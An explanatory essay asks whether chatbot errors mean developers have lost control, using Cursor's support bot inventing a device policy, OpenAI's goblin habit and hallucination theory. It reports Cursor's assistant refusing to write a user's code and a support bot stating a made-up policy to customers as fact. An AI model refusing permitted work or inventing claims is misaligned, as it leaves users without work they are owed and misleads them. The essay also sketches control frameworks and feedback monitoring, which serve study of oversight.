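# Whether AI chatbots' errors and nonsensical outputs mean that their developers have lost control of them

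## How a chatbot's answer is produced and who shapes it

An AI chatbot is a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and produces, piece by piece, text that could follow it. More than a billion people use chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, and many companies use them for customer service. Chatbots also produce output that nobody at the company wanted, such as invented facts, gibberish and insults. Some commentators see this as a sign that the company has lost control of its product. Others see ordinary defects that the company should fix and pay for.

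A small case from April 2025 drew both reactions. Some customers of Cursor, Anysphere's AI assistant for programmers, found that it logged them out whenever they switched computers. One of them wrote to customer support and got an email from "Sam", a chatbot. The email said the logouts were intentional because Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such rule. eWeek took the quotation from a Reddit post that has since disappeared.

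Angry customers spread the story on Reddit and on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a cofounder of Anysphere, then wrote on Reddit that "We have no such policy" and attributed the email to "a front-line AI support bot". Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which excerpts an article from The Register, traces the logouts to a race condition, a bug in which the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Anysphere fixed the bug, refunded the customer who had raised the matter, and began labelling AI-written support emails. The company continued to use automated help, and that December Truell told a conference that an AI help desk was handling 80% of the support tickets from Cursor's own employees (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*).

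*A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) has a phrase in its headline that eWeek also used. "Went rogue" could mean only that the bot sent an email that its owner, Anysphere, disowned, which is true. The phrase could also mean that Anysphere was unable to stop or correct the bot, or that the bot was pursuing a goal of its own, as a rogue employee might. Each reading needs different evidence, and looking for it requires knowing how such an email is produced and who had a hand in it.

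### Developer, deployer and user

The developer is the company that trains the model, the deployer is the organisation that offers it in a product, and the user is the person who types to the chatbot. Anysphere deployed Sam, but the developer of the model that wrote the email is not publicly known. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1039* lists an "Unknown LLM developer" (LLM stands for large language model) beside Anysphere. The developer and deployer are commonly different companies. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) illustrates deployment with a company that builds a customer service chatbot on another company's AI. One company can also fill both roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

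The companies' own vocabulary can mislead. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, uses "developer" for the deployer, a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's model. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's corresponding document, calls the same party the "operator".

### What happens before anyone types

A language model learns its behaviour from examples, whereas ordinary software follows instructions written by a programmer. To supply these examples, the developer first collects a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. Staff and automatic tools then clean the text and remove duplicates and some of the harmful material. The developer decides what stays without input from deployers or users, though some of them may have written web pages in the collection.

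The next stage is pre-training, in which the model receives a passage and predicts the next piece of it. When the prediction is off, an algorithm slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each of its many small processing nodes acts on the others. According to Bengio and colleagues, this process takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Everything the model learns is spread across the weights, so an engineer at Anysphere could not have found the one-device rule there as a line of text and deleted it.

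After pre-training, a model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further. Part of this training uses examples of good answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The scores, called rewards, may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the result. By choosing the rewards, the developer shapes the model's behaviour only indirectly.

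OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how indirectly a developer can shape a chatbot's answers. After the company launched its model GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced the increase to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The company had trained this personality with a reward for playful language, and in 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score answers higher if they mentioned goblins or gremlins. The habit then appeared in answers without the Nerdy setting. OpenAI explains that habits learned under one condition can spread to others during training, and that answers containing this one were used as examples in later training. Nobody at OpenAI had intended the model to mention goblins more often, but all the rewards involved were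 the company's own.

Usually only the developer can change a model's weights. Some developers sell deployers a limited form of extra training, and some publish a model's weights, which anyone with suitable hardware can then alter. Users of a finished chatbot cannot change the weights directly, though the developer may use their feedback in the next round of training.

### From the question to the answer

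When a customer writes to a bot like Sam, the model receives a system prompt before the customer's message. This is a set of instructions that the user normally never sees. Lawfare quotes one from the system prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, about leaving out bullet points and headers when a user asks for that. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause of its models' goblin habit, so the new model had the habit too. The company responded by adding an instruction to the system prompt for Codex, its programming tool. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* reported that the instruction forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

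A company can rewrite such a prompt in minutes without retraining the model, and both developer and deployer may contribute to it. In OpenAI's scheme, the company's own instructions override the deployer's, and the deployer's override the user's. The deployer may not know that OpenAI has added a message. Users still have some influence, since they write the question and can often save standing preferences. OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove the ban on goblins. All these instructions reach the model as text, and its training determines how likely it is to follow them. An instruction such as "never invent a policy" would therefore make invented policies rarer but could not rule them out.

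The model then produces its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds the token to the text and has the model compute new scores for the next one.

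In an invented example, the reply so far reads "Your subscription works on", and only three continuations have any real chance: "any" with a score of 2, "several" with 1 and "one" with 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%, so roughly one customer in eleven would see the start of a one-device rule. At a temperature of 0.5, the chance of "one" falls below 2%. Once the software has drawn "one", every later token builds on it, and the email may even give a reason for the rule. Marcus Merrell of the app-testing firm Sauce Labs, quoted by eWeek, listed "non-deterministic results" among Sam's problems alongside hallucination, meaning that the same question can bring different answers. A temperature close to zero removes nearly all of this variation, but it doesn't prevent the error when the false continuation has the highest score.

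The developer sets the temperature, and many developers let deployers adjust it. A customer writing to a support address has no such dial.

Before the answer reaches the user, it may pass through a filter, a separate program that checks text and blocks or replaces what it flags. Some filters also check the user's message. A filter doesn't change the model's weights, so the model would keep producing the same text even if the filter blocked it. Developers run their own filters, and deployers can add others. Each filter looks for particular kinds of text, so one for abusive language would have passed Sam's email, which was polite and grammatical. To stop that email, Anysphere would have needed to check each reply against its actual policies or have an employee read the drafts.

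This computation runs on specialised chips in data centres, which the developer owns or rents. A deployer that uses published weights can also run the model on its own machines. A fault in a chip, or in the software that divides the work among many chips, can distort the scores and make the model produce tokens it would otherwise almost never produce. The answer then goes wrong even though the training, the prompt and the filter are sound, and whoever operates the machines has to fix the fault.

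The word "chatbot" therefore covers more than a model. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes the same point about its own products, which also include memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage rules. In Sam's case, Anysphere, as the deployer, let replies go out without human involvement, under a human first name and without labeling them as AI-generated. If the model came from another company, that company likely produced the weights that generated the invented sentence.

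### Four kinds of bad output

An output error is any output that doesn't do what the developer or the user intended. Sam's email is an example of a hallucination, a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* would call it a "confabulation", because the system filled a gap with something plausible. It uses "hallucination" only for errors like a wrong number or a made-up citation. Most writers use "hallucination" for both.

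Nonsensical output is text with no sensible relation to the prompt, such as stray foreign characters or endless repetition. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and Bengio and colleagues note that this reasoning sometimes becomes irrelevant or repetitive. A less clear case is the chatbot of the bank Virgin Money, which replied "Please don't use words like that" when a customer used the word "Virgin". CX Today's *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* attributes this to a hallucination. But the cause is not established, because the reply contains no false claim and a crude list of forbidden words could also have produced it.

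A chatbot's output can be harmful or offensive without being false or nonsensical. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a London musician, could not get the parcel company DPD's chatbot to connect him with a human, and began asking it for other things. Fortune (2024) reported that the bot called itself "useless" and DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world". Beauchamp said it also wrote a poem about how terrible the company was and swore at him.

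The last kind is a failure to follow an instruction. A month before the one-device rule incident, Cursor's coding assistant refused to write some code for a user. The reason it gave, as quoted by eWeek, was that writing the code "would be completing your work".

The kinds overlap, and which one applies can depend on whose intention counts. DPD's bot wrote its poem because a user asked for one, but the poem embarrassed DPD, which had deployed the bot. The labels also describe only the visible output, whereas OpenAI sorts its risks by cause: a model may pursue the wrong objective, make a mistake while pursuing the right one, or do harm by following a harmful instruction. In its example of a wrong objective, a user asks an assistant to "clean up my desktop" and loses all the files on it. An assistant that understood the request but made a mistake carrying it out could cause the same loss.

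### Two claims about errors

The first of two claims to test is that errors like these show the developer is not in control. The argument is that Anysphere did not want an invented policy and OpenAI did not want goblins, so both would have prevented these outputs if they had been able to steer their systems. According to a Gizmodo headline, the Nerdy personality "got out of control". Developers concede part of the premise. OpenAI writes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" its specification, and Askell and colleagues say much the same of Claude. Whether a gap between intention and output amounts to a loss of control depends on how the term is defined, and researchers and lawmakers do not all use the same definition.

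The second claim is that a developer who can find, block and fix errors is in control and answers for them. OpenAI, for example, traced the goblins to a reward and removed it, and Truell disowned the policy while his company changed how it labelled its emails. Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, told business leaders in a post quoted by Goldman that AI cannot take responsibility for its mistakes, "so it falls on you". In this case "you" was Anysphere, which deployed Sam, but the claim is about developers, and Sam's developer may be another company.

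Who controls a chatbot and who is responsible for its errors are different questions. Whether a bad output shows a loss of control is a factual question, once the meaning of "control" is settled. Responsibility also involves who owes an explanation, a correction or compensation, and engineering knowledge alone can't settle that. Control and responsibility don't always belong to the same party. The keeper of an escaped tiger has lost control of it but may still have to pay for the damage it does. A firm that rents out servers could shut down a chatbot running on them within seconds, but it would be odd to blame that firm for a rule about logins that the chatbot invented.

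## What it means to control a system whose outputs vary

A chatbot's developer can switch it off at any time but can't predict exactly what it will write next. Whether the developer controls it depends on what control means, and philosophers, engineers and statisticians have defined the word in ways that lead to different answers.

### Driving a system into a chosen state

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed in *Elbow Room*, a 1984 book on free will, that A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Drivers control their cars because they can make them turn left, turn right or stop as they choose. Flying isn't one of a car's normal states, so a car's inability to fly doesn't mean that its driver lacks control.

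Control in this sense is an ability, so A can have it without using it. A driver who misses a turning while daydreaming still has control of the car. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought Dennett should have been more concrete about the word "can". McCarthy's draft *Review of The Intentional Stance and Elbow Room for AI* (1988) does this with automata, simple machines that send each other signals. Automaton 1 can put automaton 3 into state 7 by time 10 if some sequence of signals from automaton 1 would have that effect, even if the signals it actually sends do not. By the same test, Anysphere could have stopped the email from Cursor's support bot Sam, for instance by having an employee check the drafts, so the fact that the email went out doesn't prove that Anysphere lacked control in Dennett's sense.

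Causing something is also different from controlling it, as Dennett (2019) pointed out in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom* by contrasting ballistic trajectories with remote control. Someone who throws a ball causes its whole flight but can't change it after letting go, whereas a drone pilot can keep correcting the drone's course. A chatbot's answer is more like the ball, because the developer fixed the weights long before and usually nobody steers the model while it writes. Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, describe ordinary token-by-token generation as "open-loop", because each step happens without feedback on how the whole answer is turning out, and early errors then compound. A developer can still shape answers in advance, as a good thrower can choose roughly where the ball will land.

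Control engineers have a mathematical version of Dennett's idea. They call a system controllable if, from any starting state, some sequence of inputs takes it to any chosen state in a finite time. Rudolf Kalman made this notion precise around 1960. A system can respond strongly to its inputs and still not be controllable. Suppose that one heater warms two identical rooms equally, and that a fraction a of each room's warmth remains after an hour. If u is the heat that each room receives, the temperatures above the outdoor level follow

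x₁(t+1) = a·x₁(t) + u(t) and x₂(t+1) = a·x₂(t) + u(t).

Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates u, so the heater has no effect on the temperature difference between the rooms. If the rooms start at the same temperature, the heater can't make one warmer than the other, however powerful it is.

### Measuring controllability in language models

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) applied these ideas to language models. In its experiments, the inputs are a user's prompts, and the user tries to control a measurable property of the answer, such as its length. For a given opening of a conversation, the reachable set contains every value of the property that some sequence of prompts can produce. The model is controllable over a range of values if a user can reach all of them from every opening. Because a single unusual opening could make the model count as uncontrollable,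 the definition also allows a small share of openings, α, to fail. In the paper's illustration, there are four possible openings, and the user asks for sentences of one to ten words. If the user can get sentences of 2, 3, 5 and 8 words from three of the four openings, the user controls those lengths at an α of 25%.

Nobody can work out the reachable set of a large model from its weights, so Cheng and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They divide the possible values into N bins and run m conversations, where m is at least N and

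m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p).

The sample will then include, with confidence 1 − δ, every bin whose probability is at least p. For ten bins, a p of 5% and 95% confidence, the formula gives 104 conversations. If a bin is still empty after that, prompts of the kind tested probably lead to it rarely or never.

In the main experiment, a program asked three small models for stories at a given level of formality between 0 and 1. After each attempt, it told the model the requested score, the actual score, and whether the story was too formal or too informal. None of the models could cover the whole range within five turns. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could do so from at least 90% of openings, but SmolLM3-3B could not. The models also tended to overshoot the requested score instead of settling on it. Larger models did better, but after a single request even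 a Qwen model with 14 billion weights missed the score by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random stories. Some tasks were much easier, such as giving an even or an odd number on request, which Gemma3-4B did almost perfectly.

These models are far weaker than the leading chatbots of late 2026, so the scores will date quickly, and Cheng and colleagues limit their conclusions to the prompts and tasks they tested. A more lasting result is that a model may not produce a value when the user asks for it, even if some other prompt would produce it. Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B both covered the whole range of formality, but Qwen3-4B stayed closer to what the program requested. Dennett's A must be able to get the state A wants, which would seem to include knowing which input produces it.

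The experiments also measured only what someone can achieve by prompting a model. A developer can also retrain it, so even if no user can get a properly formal story out of the model, its developer may still be able to train it to write one.

### Directing, modifying and shutting down

Steering a system is only one part of controlling it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research organisation Apollo Research, quote the European Union's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which mentions the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Directing a model means steering what it does, while modifying it means changing how it behaves from then on.

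Any one of these can be weak while the others are intact. The driver of a car with failed brakes can still steer it, and a mechanic can repair it later, but the driver can't stop it. A dog may come when called and stay in its kennel but still bark at the postman after months of training, so its owner can direct and stop it but has trouble modifying it. The operator of a lottery machine can't choose which ball comes out, but can put in different balls or switch off the machine.

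A chatbot resembles a lottery machine with uneven odds. If a false device rule is an unlikely continuation, lowering the temperature makes it rarer still for all customers, though the developer doesn't choose which of them get it. A company can thus have strong control over how often each kind of answer comes up even if it has little control over any single answer. But while someone who removes a ball from a lottery machine knows exactly how the odds change, developers can't always predict the effects of a change in training. OpenAI rewarded playful language and didn't expect its models to mention goblins more often as a result.

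Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem*, gives a longer list of what control involves. Besides steering, changing and stopping a thing, control includes monitoring it, understanding it and having it follow one's wishes or instructions. Each of these comes in degrees. Control can also be more or less direct. A driver who turns the wheel has more direct control than a passenger who can only tell the chauffeur where to go. It can also be more or less robust. A skilled driver keeps control of the car in bad weather or when tired, while a beginner may keep it only on a dry road after a good night's sleep. Nyholm adds that different people may hold different parts of control, which fits Sam well. Anysphere could change the bot's instructions or take it offline, only the unnamed developer or someone else with access to the weights could retrain the model, and customers exposed the false rule.

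Nobody can follow in detail how a large model arrives at a sentence, and if control required that understanding, no developer would have it. Amo Alonso and Pavone argue that engineers never fully understood jet engines or chemical reactors either, but made them dependable by measuring a few important quantities and correcting them through feedback. On their account, retraining a model is a slow form of feedback, and faster forms act while the model is writing. In one, a sensor estimates from the model's internal activity how negative the text is becoming. If the estimate leaves a chosen range, a controller makes the smallest change that brings it back, and otherwise it does nothing. On Llama-3-8B, this reduced negativity while the text stayed about as natural as before.

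Amo Alonso and Pavone warn, though, that present models can act in ways their designers "did not intend and cannot prevent". This seriously limits designers' ability to direct a model, but a company that could not have prevented a particular output may still be able to modify the model afterwards to make a repeat unlikely.

### Control relative to a goal

How much control a person has also depends on what they are trying to do. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This excludes goals that are a foregone conclusion, so humanity doesn't control the sunrise even though it reliably gets one. It also excludes success by luck. A lottery player can't reliably win without cheating, so the machine is out of the player's control with respect to that goal. The operator controls the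 same machine with respect to holding a fair draw, because they can do that reliably, even though they can't choose the result of a fair draw.

Chin and colleagues conclude that one always has to ask who is in control and at what level. An organization can lose control at a lower level without losing it at a higher one. When Sam emailed a customer an incorrect answer, Anysphere still ran the support service and could change how it worked.

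The definition also allows some failures. Chin and colleagues note that engineers may set a goal of 95% uptime for a piece of equipment, meaning that it works within its specified conditions 95% of the time. A company could likewise aim for 96% correct answers and reliably meet that goal while four answers in every hundred are wrong. But Chin and colleagues let the context and whoever sets the goal determine what counts as reliable, so a company could stay "in control" simply by setting a low goal.

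### Stable variation

Statisticians have an older test, which compares a process with its own past record rather than with anyone's ambitions for it. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Telephone Laboratories, developed it in the 1920s and set it out in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product* (1931). He was studying factories, where no two parts come out exactly alike. Most of the variation comes from many small causes that are always present. Some of it has a particular cause, such as a worn tool or a bad batch of metal, which statisticians now call a special cause. Shewhart called a process "in control" when only the ever-present causes are at work, because people can then use its past to predict, within limits, how it will vary.

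A process can be in control in this sense and still make defective parts. A machine that spoils about 4% of its parts week after week is in control. A machine that normally spoils 0.1% is out of control if its rate suddenly rises to 2%, even though that is still lower than the first machine's rate.

The same method works for a chatbot. Suppose that a company's staff check 1,000 answers every day and usually find errors in 4% of them. The number of errors will vary even if nothing about the chatbot changes, just as the number of heads varies when someone tosses 1,000 coins every day. If each answer has the same 4% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the daily error rate is √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000), or about 0.62 percentage points. Shewhart put the limits three standard deviations to either side of the usual rate:

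4% ± 3 × √(0.04 × 0.96 / 1,000) ≈ 4% ± 1.9%, or about 2.1% to 5.9%.

A day at 5% has ten more errors than usual, which is normal variation. Staff who search for a cause will probably waste their time, and they may do harm if they rewrite a good system prompt in response. A day at 9% has 90 errors instead of the usual 40. That is eight standard deviations above the normal rate, far too many for chance, so there is a special cause to look for, perhaps a new system prompt or a fault in the machines that run the model. A day at 1% would also be worth investigating, since the people checking the answers may have missed some errors.

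Setting the limits at three standard deviations is a compromise between avoiding false alarms and detecting small changes quickly. A stable process produces a false alarm only about once a year, but if the true error rate rose permanently from 4% to 5%, only about one day in nine would fall outside the limits. Checking fewer answers also widens the limits. With 100 answers a day instead of 1,000, the upper limit would be almost 10%, and the staff would mistake a day at 9% for normal variation.

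An error rate inside its limits may still be unacceptable. A chatbot that got 40% of its answers wrong on average would be in control in Shewhart's sense as long as the daily rate stayed between about 35% and 45%. The rate also counts every error equally. A single answer that recommended a lethal dose of a medicine would raise that day's rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, too little to notice on the chart.

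The error rate also depends on which questions customers ask, and these change from day to day. Suppose that a quarter of the questions are technical, with an error rate of 10%, and the rest are simple, with an error rate of 2%. The overall rate is then 4%. If the company's app breaks down one morning and nine-tenths of that day's questions are technical, the overall rate will rise to about 9% even though the chatbot hasn't changed. The rise has a special cause, which is the app's breakdown. Similarly, a larger share of simple questions can hide a decline in the chatbot's accuracy on technical ones.

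Shewhart's notion of control also doesn't require a controller. The number of atoms that decay each minute in a large lump of uranium varies within predictable limits, but nobody can direct it. A stable error rate therefore doesn't prove that the developer has control in Dennett's sense. It does make the system easier to modify, because the developer can tell whether a change has had an effect.

### Keeping within constraints

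Engineers who try to prevent plane crashes and chemical accidents can't be satisfied with a stable average. One of them, Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed an approach called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply it to systems that contain AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. In STAMP, a controller acts on a process through actuators and monitors it through sensors. It has to keep the whole system within its safety constraints, which are limits on what may happen. If a system with such controls ends up outside its constraints, Barrett and colleagues write, "this is because control has been lost".

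People have mostly used STAMP to prevent accidents, but Barrett and colleagues say it works equally well for other kinds of loss. One of Anysphere's constraints might have been that its support bot must not tell customers about rules that don't exist. Sam's email would have broken that constraint. On the STAMP view, Anysphere would have lost control over it when the email went out, even if every other email that week was correct.

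This verdict concerns the whole arrangement more than the model. Barrett and colleagues stress that an AI may operate exactly as its developer trained it and still create a hazard. They look for causes in every part of the loop, including the controller's picture of the process, the sensors, the actuators and the delays between them. In Sam's case, the company's sensor for invented policies seems to have been customer complaints, which arrive only after the damage is done.

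Losing control in STAMP's sense is less dramatic than it sounds, because people may still be able to shut the system down. Whether control has been lost also depends heavily on how the constraint is worded. If the constraint is that no more than 6% of a day's answers may be wrong, a day at 5% is fine, and STAMP and Shewhart's chart give the same result. If the constraint is that no answer may ever be wrong, practically every chatbot is out of control. Even with only one error in 10,000 answers, a bot that gives 1,000 answers a day would break that constraint on about one day in ten. The approach is most useful when engineers reserve absolute constraints for outcomes that must never happen, such as advice to take a lethal dose, and build checks specifically for those outcomes.

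### "Loss of control" in other industries

Some industries use the phrase "loss of control" for quite brief events. Stix and colleagues looked at how official documents in several sectors use it. In driving, it can mean that a car rotates in a way that takes it off the driver's intended path, so a driver who skids on ice for two seconds, recovers and drives home has lost control in this sense. In aviation, it can mean that an aircraft deviates from its intended flightpath, which may happen for a moment while the pilots can still fly it. It can also mean that a remote pilot is unable to command a drone, for example because the radio link is lost, though the drone may still follow its planned route exactly.

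Other sectors use the phrase for very different things:

| Sector | What "loss of control" can refer to |
|---|---|
| Nuclear power | A chain reaction that leads to an explosion, as at Chernobyl, or the loss of a licensed radioactive source |
| Cybersecurity | Unauthorised access to personal information |
| Defence | An adversary taking over a weapon, or the theft of information |
| Pharmaceuticals | The uncontrollable spread of chronic or latent infections |

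Stix and colleagues conclude that these definitions are too varied to be of much use for AI. They add that other sectors have not had to deal with a system that might itself cause the loss of control.

The skid is still a partly helpful comparison for Sam's email, because the bot's output left the path Anysphere intended and the company corrected it afterwards. But a driver in a skid turns the wheel and the car doesn't respond. Nobody at Anysphere was trying to steer Sam when the email went out, so the company was more like a driver who had taken both hands off the wheel on a straight road.

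The word "control" thus has a strict and a loose sense, both legitimate. In the strict sense, a system is under control only while it behaves as it should, so one false email or one skid ends it. In the loose sense, a developer has control as long as it can generally steer the system, change it and stop it, and the errors stay within predictable limits. Strict control is easy to lose and often easy to regain, and most people who have driven for many winters have lost it at some time. Losing control in the loose sense is rarer and much more serious. Two people who argue about whether Sam was out of control may therefore agree about everything that happened. But it would be a mistake to conclude that Anysphere lost control in the strict sense and then be as alarmed as if it had lost control in the loose sense.

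## Why chatbots make mistakes, and how a mistake differs from a misaligned aim

Nobody has published an explanation of why Sam invented the one-device rule, but language models invent things so often that researchers have developed a general theory of hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, presents the best-known version. It opens with a small test of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. The researchers asked it for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

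### How pre-training leads to false statements

According to the theory, writing only true statements is at least as hard as judging whether a given statement is true, because a model that writes only true statements must somehow separate them from false ones.

To make this precise, let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, and assume that the training text contains only valid statements. The judging test then consists half of statements drawn from the same source as the training text and half of random members of E. The model takes this test through its own probabilities. A statement counts as accepted if the model would write it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements. If err is the probability that the model writes something false, and err_judge is the share of the test that it gets wrong, then

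err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training source. A weather forecaster is calibrated in a similar sense if it rains on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain.

The factor of 2 comes from looking at the two ways to fail the judging test. The first is to accept a false statement. The model writes such a statement with a probability above 1/|E|, but the statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_judge. The second is to reject valid statements. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the training source. Very little of this can go to valid statements, because there are at most |V|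 of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest has to go to false ones.

If the training text never mentions a woman's birthday, a model might spread its guesses evenly over 365 dates. Each date then gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all. It classifies the false half of the test correctly and the true half incorrectly, which makes err_judge 1/2. Because the model accepts nothing, δ is zero, and the bound gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is almost the same, at 364/365.

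The bound is informative only if false statements greatly outnumber valid ones, as with dates, and the model is roughly calibrated. For a yes-or-no question, |V|/|E| is 1 and the bound is useless, although a separate theorem covers multiple choice. Pre-training encourages calibration, because a model with a large δ could predict its training text better by rescaling its probabilities, but later training may destroy it. The bound also assumes error-free training text. This assumption matters less, because Kalai and colleagues expect the falsehoods in real text to raise the error rate further.

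The theory gives a simpler rule for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. The rate of false statements about them should be at least about the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of the birthday facts appear once, a pre-trained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of them. One-off facts matter because they indicate how many facts are missing altogether. Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate. For example, if a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, roughly a fifth of future sightings will be of new species.

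The word "about" is needed because the exact theorem subtracts three terms: δ, a small term that depends on the number of possible answers, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a calibrated model, these corrections lower the guaranteed error rate from 20% to below 8% with a million examples, and to about 18% with 100 million.

As the theory would predict, models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear repeatedly in the training text. But they have often invented references to books and articles, even though many real books and articles also appear there repeatedly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in Nature, suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. A poor fit between model and task also explains why DeepSeek-V3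 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The model receives the word as a few tokens rather than as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled out the word and found one D.

### Why later training leaves some of them in place

Developers have removed many false statements in the later stages of training. Kalai and colleagues argue that others remain partly because of how developers test their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than abstaining. Even a random guess at a birthday scores an average of 1/365 of a point. Nine of the ten popular tests the researchers examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty, and developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods.

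OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) illustrates the effect with SimpleQA, a set of short and often obscure factual questions. The older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. Its successor gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. Judged only on accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, even though it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

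The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. If the model should answer only when it is more than t likely to be right, the penalty should be t/(1 − t) points. For a threshold of 75%, that is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. With a probability p of being right, a guess then earns on average

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 3 = 4p − 3.

A guess loses 0.6 points on average at 60% confidence and gains 0.6 at 90%. At 75% it averages zero, the same score as "I don't know". (The 2025 paper misprints the 3-point penalty for a wrong answer as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile above 67%.) The rule only helps if the model's confidence is accurate. A model that is right 60% of the time when it is 90% confident will keep answering and lose points on average.

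### Error rates in 2026 tests

The Nature paper also tested a way to reduce hallucination on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice and compared its answers. If they agreed, it gave the first one. Otherwise, it abstained. The shares below were calculated by subtraction from the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
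|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also removed some of every model's correct answers, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved all four models' scores at every penalty. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" to every question.

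Another test, AA-Omniscience, comes from the firm Artificial Analysis. According to figures from spring 2026 on the website Live in the Future, the hallucination rate on this test was 86% for GPT-5.5, 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. The rate covers only the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer to them rather than, say, declining to answer. It is therefore higher than the share of the whole test that the model got wrong. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly, so it was wrong on 86% of the other 43%, which is 37% of the whole test.

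Newer models have since replaced all seven. Both tests also use difficult questions, so a chatbot should be wrong much less often when it summarises a web page or answers an everyday question.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Several papers prove that hallucination is unavoidable for particular kinds of model and particular definitions of hallucination. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) proved an early form of the result about arbitrary facts, for calibrated pre-trained models that generate text without a prompt. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this framework defines truth only by the source of the training text, so if that source is Wikipedia, any statement absent from Wikipedia counts as a hallucination, even if it is true.

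*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) makes a much broader claim, that every language model a computer can run will sometimes hallucinate. The proof uses results from learning theory, and its core idea is a diagonal argument. If we number all the models, we can choose a "truth" in which the correct answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. A refinement makes every model wrong about infinitely many questions.

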